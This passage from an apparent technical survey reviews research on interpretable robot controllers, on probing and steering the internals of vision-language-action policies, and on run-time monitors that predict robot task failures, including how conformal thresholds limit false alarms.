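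So readable controllers often perform only slightly worse, but on the harder tasks they are readable only in principle, because nobody can keep track of 9,757 nodes. An engineer can still see which measurements a circuit uses. On the humanoid task, an average of 275 of the 376 inputs were connected, and the torso's velocity had the most connections. She could therefore predict that a broken sensor with no connection would do no harm, but she couldn't use the list of connections to predict when the humanoid will fall.

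All these controllers also receive measured quantities such as positions and speeds. Even the Pong tree used coordinates extracted from the screen rather than the image. A robot that has to find a mug with a camera would need another component, probably a neural network, to turn images into measurements, and errors in that component could cause failures.

A compromise is to use a small neural network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how interpretable such networks are in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023). For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's output from the robot's state. Each path through the tree describes a situation, such as "the pendulum is near upright and turning slowly". A network scores well if a neuron's output varies little within a situation, if one neuron carries much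 more information about a situation than any other, and if each neuron responds mainly to one situation.

A design called a neural circuit policy performed best on most of these measures. In a simulated half-cheetah, one of the policy's neurons was most active when the gait was at risk, such as when a foot touched down early or the body began to flip forwards, so its activity could be useful for a warning system.

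However, Wang and colleagues judged the explanations by their length and by how many new concepts they introduced. An earlier study had linked these features to how quickly people respond and how satisfied they are, but that doesn't show that anyone can predict a fall. On the simplest tasks, only one of the measures, how far one neuron stands out from the rest, correlated more than weakly with even these features.

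### Testing the readers

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people directly in *STL*. They used signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements about time, such as "stay out of the red zone for the first 20 seconds and reach the flag at some point". Engineers use formulas in this notation to constrain a robot's plans, and some algorithms learn them from data. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such formulas interpretable, and no paper had tested this claim on anyone but its own authors.

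The participants were 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue, whether some permitted plan would let blue lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. The opponents never moved, and the participants had practised with feedback beforehand.

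Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would score 50% on average.

Unfamiliar symbols can't be the main reason. Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people tended to prefer the text. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 participants most familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

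The pattern of errors matters more for safety than the average. People tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, even though the question was about all plans. An engineer who reads a controller this way will confirm that it can work but miss the case where it fails.

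The results don't transfer directly to trees like VIPER's, because the participants judged constraints on plans rather than a controller's own rules. The task was also new to all the participants, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. People do better on narrower questions. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a course in formal specification recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but answered correctly about incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

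Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether teaching helps by comparing people who received no active learning, people who learned actively, and people who also got feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but the three groups didn't differ significantly, so the higher average is not evidence that the teaching worked. Brown University's *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* describes software that may work better, which drills learners on the specific mistakes that novices and experts make with a related logic.

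### Readable for a machine

The best defense of readable controllers is that they should be read mainly by a verifier, a program that checks every case, rather than by people, who get tired and may stop at the first winning plan. A controller is easier to verify if it divides the possible states into pieces and follows a simple rule in each one, even if there are far too many pieces for a person to read.

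There is good evidence that readable controllers are faster to check. Bastani and colleagues measured how far a state in Atari Pong could change before the controller's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for their decision tree. For a neural network, a leading verifier of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. It is also easier to prove that a controller is bad if it is simple. Cyranka and colleagues couldn't prove how badly the deep network scored in its worst swing-up runs, because the error margins grew too large as the calculation passed through its wide layers.

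A simple structure also makes it possible to repair a controller without retraining it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a repair procedure for logic circuits. The thresholds on a circuit's inputs divide the possible states into cells, and the circuit outputs one fixed action in each cell. A verifier calculates a region that contains everywhere the system could go. If this region touches a forbidden zone, ReachECO looks for different actions that would keep the system out of that zone.

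The harmful action may have come several steps earlier, because a car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes. ReachECO therefore works backwards until it finds a step where a different action still helps. It then picks a set of changes that don't conflict, adds a small patch to the circuit that alters only those cells, and runs the verifier again.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers that must avoid hitting a car in front. The verifier then certified all five as safe for unlimited time under the modelled physics. When they specified in advance which states make a crash unavoidable, the procedure took about two seconds on average. With the same information, retraining and rechecking conventional networks took about 1,760 seconds and changed behaviour in many more places. In a docking task, repairing the controller with the most unsafe moves changed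 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

In another task, a simulated car had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 rollouts, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO made the car certifiable in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original car would ever have failed. The rollouts may have missed a rare failure, or the verifier's region may have included states the car can't reach.

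These systems have only a few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important remaining challenge. The humanoid is one of these larger systems. Its circuit takes 376 inputs and controls its walking about as well as a neural network does, but the circuit has too many lookup tables for a person to follow, and the humanoid has far more moving parts than any system ReachECO has repaired.

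## What has looking inside trained robot policies shown about how they fail?

Researchers study vision-language-action models by recording their activations while they control a robot, looking for patterns in those activations, and changing them to see what the robot does differently. They have become fairly good at changing what robots do, and they have some explanations for known failures. None of the studies in this section used a policy's internals to predict a new kind of failure and then confirmed the prediction.

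### How researchers read and change activations

A VLA divides its input into pieces called tokens, such as a patch of the camera image or part of a word, and also has tokens for the actions it is computing. The network is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. π0.5 has a large part that processes images and the instruction, and a smaller part, the action expert, that produces movements. The action expert has 18 layers and keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each of 50 future actions.

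A linear probe tests whether a policy's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the activations in many situations, together with a fact such as which way the gripper was moving. They then give each activation a weight so that the weighted sum predicts the fact. If the prediction also works on new recordings, the activations contain the information, but the policy may not use it. For example, a probe might find the colour of the tablecloth in the activations even if the colour doesn't affect how the arm moves.

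Single activations often mean little by themselves, because a network can spread one concept over many numbers and use one number for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It turns the activations *h* into a list of features *z*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from the few that aren't. In a common version, training minimises

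‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zᵢ*|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by *λ*, that grows with the features' total activity. Grant and colleagues instead enforce sparsity directly, by keeping the 64 largest features for each token and setting the rest to zero. Their loss therefore needs only the reconstruction error and a small term that reactivates unused features.

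A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the policy still works. Grant and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders on activations averaged over π0.5's 50 action tokens. These autoencoders captured more than 95% of the variation, but running the policy on their reconstructions cut its success rate on LIBERO from 89.9% to 3.3%. With autoencoders that treated each token separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

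To steer a policy, researchers make a feature stronger or weaker while the robot is running. Each feature has a fixed direction *d* in the space of activations, so multiplying its strength *z* by a factor *α* changes the activations to

*h* + (*α* − 1) *z* *d*

Setting *α* to 0 turns the feature off, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 1.5 makes the feature 50% stronger. If changing *α* makes the robot move differently, the feature affects behaviour, at least at that strength.

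Activation injection is a cruder method. Researchers record a policy's activations while it performs task A. They then run the policy on task B, with task B's scene and instruction, and at every time step replace some of its activations with those recorded at the same step of task A.

### Injecting one task into another

Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts on five VLAs and, as a control, on ACT, a smaller policy without language. They tested whether a policy has a concept of its task, such as picking up the cup, or stores a path to where the cup used to be. They reasoned that a policy with a concept would apply it to the objects in scene B, while one with a stored path would repeat the movements of task A.

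Researchers overwrote the last two layers of π0.5's action expert for all 50 action tokens. Over 1,968 episodes, the robot completed task B only 2.6% of the time and followed task A's path 99.6% of the time.

The 99.6% is an override rate, which depends on how one compares movements. Grant and colleagues took the action in the injected run and calculated its cosine similarity to the actions in ordinary runs of both tasks. This measure is 1 if two actions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the action scores 0.7 for task A and 0.2 for task B, it counts towards A. If the two scores differ by no more than 0.05, the comparison is a tie, and the main override rate leaves it out. (The paper's formula counts time steps, although its text speaks of episodes.)

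Leaving out ties can inflate the override rate. Suppose 60 of 100 comparisons are ties, 39 favour task A and one favours task B. The rate is then 39/40, or 97.5%, even though fewer than half of the actions clearly resembled task A.

| Policy | Success at task B | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
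| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (based on hand velocity) |

Ties made up only 0.3% of the comparisons for π0.5, so they barely affect its result. For X-VLA they made up 60%, and including them lowers the override rate from nearly 100% to 39.5%. For GR00T the choice of measure matters more than the ties. Its override rate is 57.0% when measured by the direction of the action and 6.7% when measured by the velocity of the robot's hand.

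The lower figures are also averages of very different results. SmolVLA's 52.1% averages an override rate of 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language part. GR00T's rate ranged from 33.3% on the Long suite to 85.6% on the Goal suite. ACT could not serve as a control for this test because injecting activations at the chosen point didn't change its actions.

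Any large disturbance might push a policy into some familiar movement, so Grant and colleagues also injected random directions of the same size into π0.5. These usually stopped the robot from doing its task, but the override rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes, about what chance would give, so the content of the recorded activations matters. They also mixed recorded and live activations. At a quarter of full strength, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A, and at half strength 34 did.

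Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real industrial arm, the UR10e, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected a block-stacking task while the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the two tasks swapped, it carried out the injected task in 18 of 26 runs, and the other eight went wrong only after the gripper failed to hold the soft toy. Without injection, the arm never did the other task. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm grasped and released at the recorded position, closing its gripper on air or on the wrong block.

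### What the injected runs leave open

Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when someone moves an object slightly. The 50 runs are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the method practically guaranteed the result.

Like a diffusion policy, π0.5 starts from random noise, which it corrects in ten steps. The last layer of the action expert determines each correction. If researchers overwrite that layer, the corrections are the recorded ones, whatever the camera sees. In the recorded run, the corrections added up to the recorded action minus the noise that it started from. Added to new noise, they give

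action = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise)

If the noise is also the same, the policy outputs exactly the recorded action, as Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. They reused the recorded noise on the real arm, so it was playing back a recording. It would have reached for the old position even if the unmodified policy were perfect at following objects. (Most of the simulated runs used fresh noise, so they reproduced the recorded actions less exactly.)

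Without injection, the same π0.5 on the same arm reached the object in its new position, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that "the coordinate locking belongs to the injected program". Any policy's last layers have to contain a particular movement, because the motors need one. A policy that failed whenever an object moved could score 50 out of 50 on this test, and so could one that coped perfectly. Failures depend on whether the policy computes a suitable new movement from each new image, and overwriting the last layers removes that step.

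The override rate is also a loose measure of whether the robot follows a path. When Grant and colleagues shuffled the recorded steps before injecting them, π0.5 still had an override rate of 87.0%, although an arm can't trace a path whose steps come in random order. Comparing the hand's whole trajectory is more convincing, and it was closer to task A's in 87.0% of 338 episodes. In episodes from the Long suite, it was closer in only 45.8%, and they attribute the lower figure to the length of the tasks.

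The best evidence for the memorised-position account is the behaviour of unmodified policies, such as their low scores on *LIBERO-PRO* when objects were moved. Grant and colleagues report that in one long task, π0.5 failed with all the starting layouts from 25 consecutive random seeds, but succeeded with 23 and 20 out of 25 in the neighbouring batches. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed every time in a batch of 25, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23. This suggests that some policies consistently fail on particular arrangements of objects. Ordinary rollouts revealed these failures, and the injection experiments offer at most a plausible explanation for them.

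### Does the policy use the instruction?

Looking inside is more informative about why some policies don't follow instructions. A policy that fails to encode the instruction needs a better language model, while one that encodes it but doesn't use it needs training scenes where the correct action depends on the instruction. The two faults can produce the same behavior.

Grant and colleagues found that a probe on the late layers of each VLA could distinguish kinds of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated ones, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Replacing the object's name with another made no significant difference to where the robot's hand ended up in any of three suites. Changing the prompt evidently changes the policy's internal activity, but a probe can separate an empty prompt from a full sentence even if the network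 doesn't understand the word "don't", so the probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how well the policy grasps meaning.

They also ran a better test, because it left the camera and most of the network working normally. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, and π0.5 completed the intended task in only 12 of 150 episodes. They then calculated the average difference between its activations with the true instruction and with filler, and added a vector in that direction to the activations at one early layer. This raised the number of successes to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random vector of the same size gave 6 successes, and a vector calculated from another task gave 2.

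π0.5 still had to find the object and work out how to move, so this is good evidence that the early layers hold the goal in a form that the rest of the policy uses. The method needed adapting to each network, though. A single direction never worked on SmolVLA, which needed a different push for each word position. OpenVLA-OFT barely responded even to that version, with 8 successes in 30 compared with 6 for filler alone. The experiment also only restores goals that the policy can already carry out, and doesn't test whether a push could defeat a competing instruction.

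Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied smaller changes in wording. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming objects that weren't in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the altered instructions, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the original instruction, and measured how this changed the error in predicting the demonstrator's action. A large change means the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the action.

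Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions but were comparatively insensitive to general words and absent objects. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't there had almost the same effect as using a synonym. One might therefore expect a robot told to fetch a banana in a kitchen without bananas to do whatever it usually does there. This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to predicting a failure from a model's internals. But Wulff and Cangelosi used only recorded data, so they didn't check whether the robot would behave this way. Someone could also have made the same prediction from the training scenes alone, as with OpenVLA-OFT and the empty instruction.

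The results also show that a method that works on one policy can fail on another. Because swapping activations layer by layer is slow, researchers often estimate the effects from the network's gradients, which measure how its error responds to tiny changes in each activation. These estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects for GR00T, but only 0.09 for π0.5, where they had the wrong sign for reversed directions. An engineer who had checked the estimates on GR00T and then relied on them for π0.5 would have identified the wrong layers as the cause of a failure.

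The size of a change in the network's activations also poorly predicts how much its output will change. Reversing "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on GR00T's output but barely changed the overall pattern of its activations.

### Who decides what a feature means?

Explanations of this kind depend on naming features or neurons correctly. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, took names from the language model that a VLA is built on. Certain neurons each add a fixed vector to the activations, and they compared this vector with the model's vocabulary to list the words that match it best. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 words had something in common. Such patterns were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained policy outputs only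 movements.

Häon and colleagues then hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA that were associated with words related to "fast" or "slow", and fixed their activity at a chosen strength during LIBERO's long tasks. The hand moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" groups. The standardised effect ranged from slightly negative (−0.09) to very large (1.42) across settings, so the words are a rough guide to what the neurons do. They also report steering a real arm. They didn't set out to explain failures, and their results show only that people can steer a VLA through neurons chosen by their associated words.

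*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that most features were active in only a few episodes. This suggests that they represent particular demonstrations rather than general concepts such as grasping, which fits the evidence that policies memorise movements. The finding may partly reflect how the researchers processed the activations, since a later study, MIND, reports general features when it doesn't average over tokens.

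Swann and colleagues' method for finding and naming features also leaves room for judgement. According to Jin and colleagues, Swann's group selected candidate features using activation statistics, labelled them by comparing their activity with videos of the robot, and used a trained classifier to separate general features from memorised ones. Jin and colleagues object that a feature may be active during a grasp without contributing to it. Some of the features do affect behaviour, however. Grant and colleagues mention that Swann's group used them to influence which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

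Jin and colleagues tried to rely less on human judgment. Their program finds moments when the robot's hand changes course, such as at a grasp or a release, and ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those moments. They then turned off the top features one at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, this lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while turning off random features left it at 68.7%. Turning off features chosen only for being very active lowered it by about four percentage points. So the timing of a feature's activity helps identify features that matter.

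It helped much less with π0.5. In the part that processes images and language, turning off any single feature had little effect, and average success stayed at 94% or more. In the action expert, turning off just one of the highest-ranked features cut success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, whichever ranking Jin and colleagues used. In both policies, turning off a feature chosen for its link to one task did about as much damage to other tasks. A feature that looks like "releasing the bowl" may be part of what the policy needs for every movement.

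One result suggests caution in naming a feature after the effect it has when strengthened. Jin and colleagues increased the strength of feature 948 in π0.5 by half, and the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still completed its task in all 30 trials. This feature was one of those chosen at random for the experiment, and its ranking gave no reason to expect such an effect. A highly ranked feature raised the bowl by 7.2 cm in another task. Jin and colleagues accept that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

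Correctly identifying the concept a feature represents may not be enough to detect failures. When Grant and colleagues turned off single features that they had linked to a concept, success did not change in 28% of cases for SmolVLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They suggest that the policies store the same concept in several features. If so, losing one makes no difference, and someone who watched only that feature could miss a failure.

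### Removing a failure

The most practical result so far comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied what they call state hallucination, where a robot acts as if something had happened when it hadn't. For example, an arm may close its gripper in empty air, move the empty gripper to the shelf, and open it as though putting down a mug. They don't count a grasp that touches the mug and slips.

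The definition covers only what the robot does, although the name suggests that the policy believes it is holding the mug. A policy that replays a stored movement would do the same without representing the mug. Lee and colleagues did find differences inside the network in example runs, where the policy gave less weight to the gripper and the object, and more to the background, just before a false grasp.

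To find the features involved in hallucination, the researchers sorted rollouts into clean successes, failures with hallucination and other failures, and recorded each feature's peak value in each part of the image. A feature's main score is its average peak in the hallucination failures minus the mean of its averages in the other two groups. For example, averages of 8 for hallucination failures, 2 for clean successes and 4 for other failures give a score of 8 − (2 + 4)/2 = 5. Further terms raise the total for features that separate hallucinations from other failures and lower it for features linked to success.

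Researchers picked the five highest-scoring combinations of feature and image region, and five more that were typical of success. They then trained the policy further, penalizing the first five during hallucination failures and rewarding the second five during clean successes. This changes the policy permanently, so it needs no steering while it runs.

On altered LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's hallucination rate fell from 70% to 44%, and its overall success rate rose from 26% to 58%. On RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, π0.5's hallucination rate fell from 40% to 22.9% of rollouts, and its success rate rose from 41.9% to 54.3%. In 50 rollouts on a real Franka arm, split between the two models, the rate of success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

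These are large gains, although about 11% of the behaviour that had been fine before got worse. It is less certain that the gains came from finding the right features. Lee and colleagues don't report what happens if they suppress five random features instead, or if they train the policy further on its successful rollouts. Their comparison method, which trains the policy away from its actions in failed rollouts, wrecked both policies, so it was easy to beat. The average hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 33.5% with the full method, but only to 45.8% when they chose features without regard to their place in the image. The choice of features therefore matters, but suppressing random ones might still produce part of the improvement.

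Lee and colleagues also needed labelled examples of the failure before they could look for its features. Their method repairs a known fault, but an engineer who had never seen the arm move to the shelf without holding anything couldn't have used it to predict that failure.

### From mechanisms to predictions

Looking inside policies can be useful because two policies can score the same on a benchmark while depending on different things. An engineer who knows that the mug robot's movements depend on where the shelf used to be can test it with a moved shelf first, instead of trying thousands of changes at random, and can choose a suitable remedy. The experiments on instructions come closest to identifying a remedy, because they suggest that π0.5 would benefit more from training scenes where the right action depends on the instruction than from a better grasp of language.

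Grant and colleagues do predict that policies will fail when objects move away from their trained positions, but benchmarks had already shown this. They also predict that injection will work less well on policies trained on more varied data. They tested only the quantity of data, and the injected task won in 54 of 54 episodes whether they had fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. One would expect this of any policy when overwriting the last layers determines the corrections, so more varied data may not make a difference either.

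The researchers also propose rules for diagnosing a failed robot. If it moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is probably in the action expert. If it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the part that processes images and language. The rules come from failures the researchers caused by injecting activations into one part or the other, so they may not hold for ordinary failures. For example, an arm might go confidently to the wrong mug because the vision-language part picked the wrong one. The rules need testing on naturally occurring failures before anyone relies on them, and they don't apply to policies like OpenVLA-OFT that have no separate action expert.

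A fair test would use activations from ordinary rollouts to predict the conditions in which a policy will fail, and then create those conditions. It would also compare that prediction with one from someone who had seen only the training scenes, since many known failures can be foreseen from those scenes. The features that Lee and colleagues found would be a good place to start. They become active around the moment the gripper closes on nothing, and researchers could check whether they also do so in kitchens and tasks that were not used to choose them.

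## Can a robot tell that it is about to fail?

A run-time monitor is software that runs alongside a policy and raises an alarm when the current rollout seems to be going wrong. Most monitors compute a failure score at each step and raise the alarm once the score passes a threshold. The score might measure how unfamiliar the scene is, how scattered or inconsistent the planned actions are, whether the task is progressing, or how the policy's activations compare with those from earlier rollouts.

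### Measuring a monitor

A false alarm is an alarm during a rollout that would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a failed rollout with no alarm. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Lead time is the time between the alarm and the failure that follows it.

Researchers often compare scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose two failures score 3 and 8, and three successes score 1, 2 and 5. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 1 if every failure scores higher than every success, and random guessing gives 0.5.

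The AUROC usually doesn't measure lead time, because researchers tend to calculate it from the highest score in the whole rollout. A monitor could have an AUROC of 1 even if its score only rose after the robot had dropped the mug.

### A limit on false alarms

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known upper limit. Suppose the owner of the mug robot records 49 successful rollouts and notes the highest failure score in each. She wants at most 10% of successful rollouts to set off the alarm, so she uses the 45th smallest of the 49 scores as her threshold.

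This works because, if the robot completes a 50th successful rollout under the same conditions, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 50. It causes a false alarm only if it is higher than the 45th smallest of the old scores, which would make it one of the five highest of all 50. The probability of that is 5/50, or 10%. In general, with *n* successful rollouts and a limit of *δ*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*) rounded up.

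This calculation doesn't involve any failed rollouts, so it can't be used to estimate how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that gave each rollout a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

The 10% limit also depends on new rollouts resembling the recorded ones. If the owner recorded all 49 on cloudy days, the false-alarm rate on sunny days could be anything. The 10% is also an average over the sets of 49 rollouts she might have recorded, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate.

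Lower limits require more successful rollouts. A limit of 1% requires at least 99, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and there is no *k*th score to use. With ten rollouts, the limit can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%.

### Unfamiliar scenes and scattered actions

Unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure, so a monitor that reacts only to them will raise many false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are scattered.

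FIPER uses two extra networks to measure how unfamiliar an observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Their outputs nearly match on familiar observations but tend to differ on new ones, so the size of the difference serves as a score. Both networks receive the policy's internal summary of the camera images, which Römer and colleagues consider a better guide to failure than the images themselves.

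To measure scatter, FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation, sorts the predicted hand positions into bins, and calculates their entropy. If half the samples go left of an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit, but if they spread evenly over eight bins, it is 3 bits. Variance would be a worse measure because it is also high when the policy has two clear routes. FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image rarely sets off the alarm.

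Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking them, and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones, in which a Franka arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair into place. They caused failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a method caught and the share of successes it did not flag. FIPER scored 0.78, and the best earlier method scored 0.69. FIPER's scores ranged from 0.66 on sorting to 0.96 on the chair task.

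They also compared three kinds of threshold, and tried raising the alarm when either score was high instead of both:

| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal, varying over the rollout | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both scores | Simpler, set separately for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Either score | Conformal, varying over the rollout | 98% | 82% |
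| Either score | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either score | Simpler, set separately for each time step | 100% | 95% |

FIPER caught 91% of failures, but with a threshold that has no guarantee and raised false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts. If the mug robot fails in 5% of its attempts, a monitor this accurate would catch about 45 of the 50 failures in 1,000 attempts. It would also raise about 330 false alarms, so only around one alarm in eight would be real.

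Even when an alarm required both scores to exceed their conformal thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 13% or 16%, above the limits of 1% to 10% that Römer and colleagues set. This doesn't contradict the mathematical guarantee, which doesn't cover the successful rollouts in altered scenes that the tests included. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the unfamiliarity score and to set its threshold, but the proof requires separate ones. They had only ten successful rollouts for each real task, too few for most of those limits.

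### Plans that don't match

If a policy predicts chunks of 16 actions but executes only the first eight of each, the last eight cover the same time steps as the first eight of the next chunk. When a rollout is going well, the two plans for those steps tend to agree.

Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel that uses this to detect erratic failures. One part, STAC, samples many chunks at each step and measures how much the distribution of plans for the overlapping period has changed. The other part detects failures of progress by showing video of the rollout to a vision-language model, which answers questions about whether the task is on track. Sentinel needs no examples of failure. The team tested it on simulated robots that pushed a T-shaped object, closed a box and covered an object, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair.

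Other groups have since tested STAC without the video part, and its performance varied widely. Römer and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.88 on the real chair task but 0.48 on sorting blocks, which is no better than guessing. *SAFE* (2025), a study of monitors for vision-language-action models, reports an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen tasks for the policy π0-FAST but 0.48 for the closely related π0. A good result on one policy is therefore weak evidence that STAC will work on another. *SAFE*'s tests used ten samples per step instead of the original 256, which may have hurt STAC's performance.

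Taking many samples is also too slow for a large policy controlling a real robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the two chunks that the policy generates anyway. It divides their mismatch by the distance the hand is planned to move, because small disagreements matter more in slow, precise work. A mismatch of 1 cm counts as 0.5 if the planned movement spans 2 cm, but only 0.05 if it spans 20 cm.

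Using one sample may be better than using many. In *SAFE*'s tests on unseen tasks, a version of STAC with one sample had an average AUROC of 0.74, against 0.65 with ten. One reason, Seligmann and colleagues suggest, is that when a policy could go left or right, comparing whole distributions counts routes the robot never took as disagreements.

This signal conflicts with executing longer chunks, one of the remedies for compounding errors, because doing so leaves less overlap to compare. If the robot executes every chunk to the end, there is no overlap.

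VLA-FAIL combines the mismatch with a measure of how unusual the policy's last-layer activations are. For a single activation, the measure is ((*f* − *μ*)/*σ*)², where *f* is the current value and *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation on the training data. If the mean is 5, a value of 5.3 scores 9 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.09 when it is 1. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between activations. π0.5 and similar policies start from random noise, so their activations vary even for identical images. The monitor therefore uses the same noise sample every time.

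Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with π0.5 and X-VLA on *LIBERO-Plus* and on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy on each real task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a monitor can catch most failures while most of its alarms are correct. Random guessing would score about the failure rate, so results from different tasks aren't directly comparable. On *LIBERO-Plus*, VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, while STAC averaged 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π0.5.

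The mismatch worked well when the robot made rapid, jerky movements. Unusual activations tended to work better when the robot retried an action endlessly or defaulted to a movement that didn't suit the scene. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is high, which avoids relying on the wrong score but doesn't always improve the result. On π0.5's real kitchen task, the mismatch alone scored 0.99 and the combination 0.74. The combination may also produce up to 20% false alarms if each threshold allows 10%.

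The extra computation takes only 3 milliseconds on top of X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond on top of π0.5's 77. But Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss failures where both the activations and the actions stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. For example, OpenVLA-OFT may ignore the instruction and smoothly do the usual task for a scene without raising either score.

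### Learning from past failures

The monitors described so far flag departures from normal behaviour, so they need no examples of failure. *SAFE* instead trains a small network on a VLA's last-layer activations from both successful and failed rollouts. The training labels record only whether each rollout failed, not when it went wrong. The idea came from a plot of π0-FAST's activations, where failing rollouts from different tasks clustered in the same region.

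If failures look alike across tasks, the monitor should also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. In simulation, *SAFE*'s two versions had average AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On familiar tasks, their averages of 0.82 and 0.81 were close to the best alternative's 0.81. The advantage of training on failures is therefore mainly on new tasks. In one set of simulations with π0, the AUROC of a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.53 on unseen ones, while that of the better *SAFE* version fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

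A policy's apparent confidence in its outputs was nearly useless for predicting failure, since a policy can assign high probability to an action that fails. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which choose each action from a list of allowed values, monitors that used the probabilities of the chosen values averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on unseen tasks.

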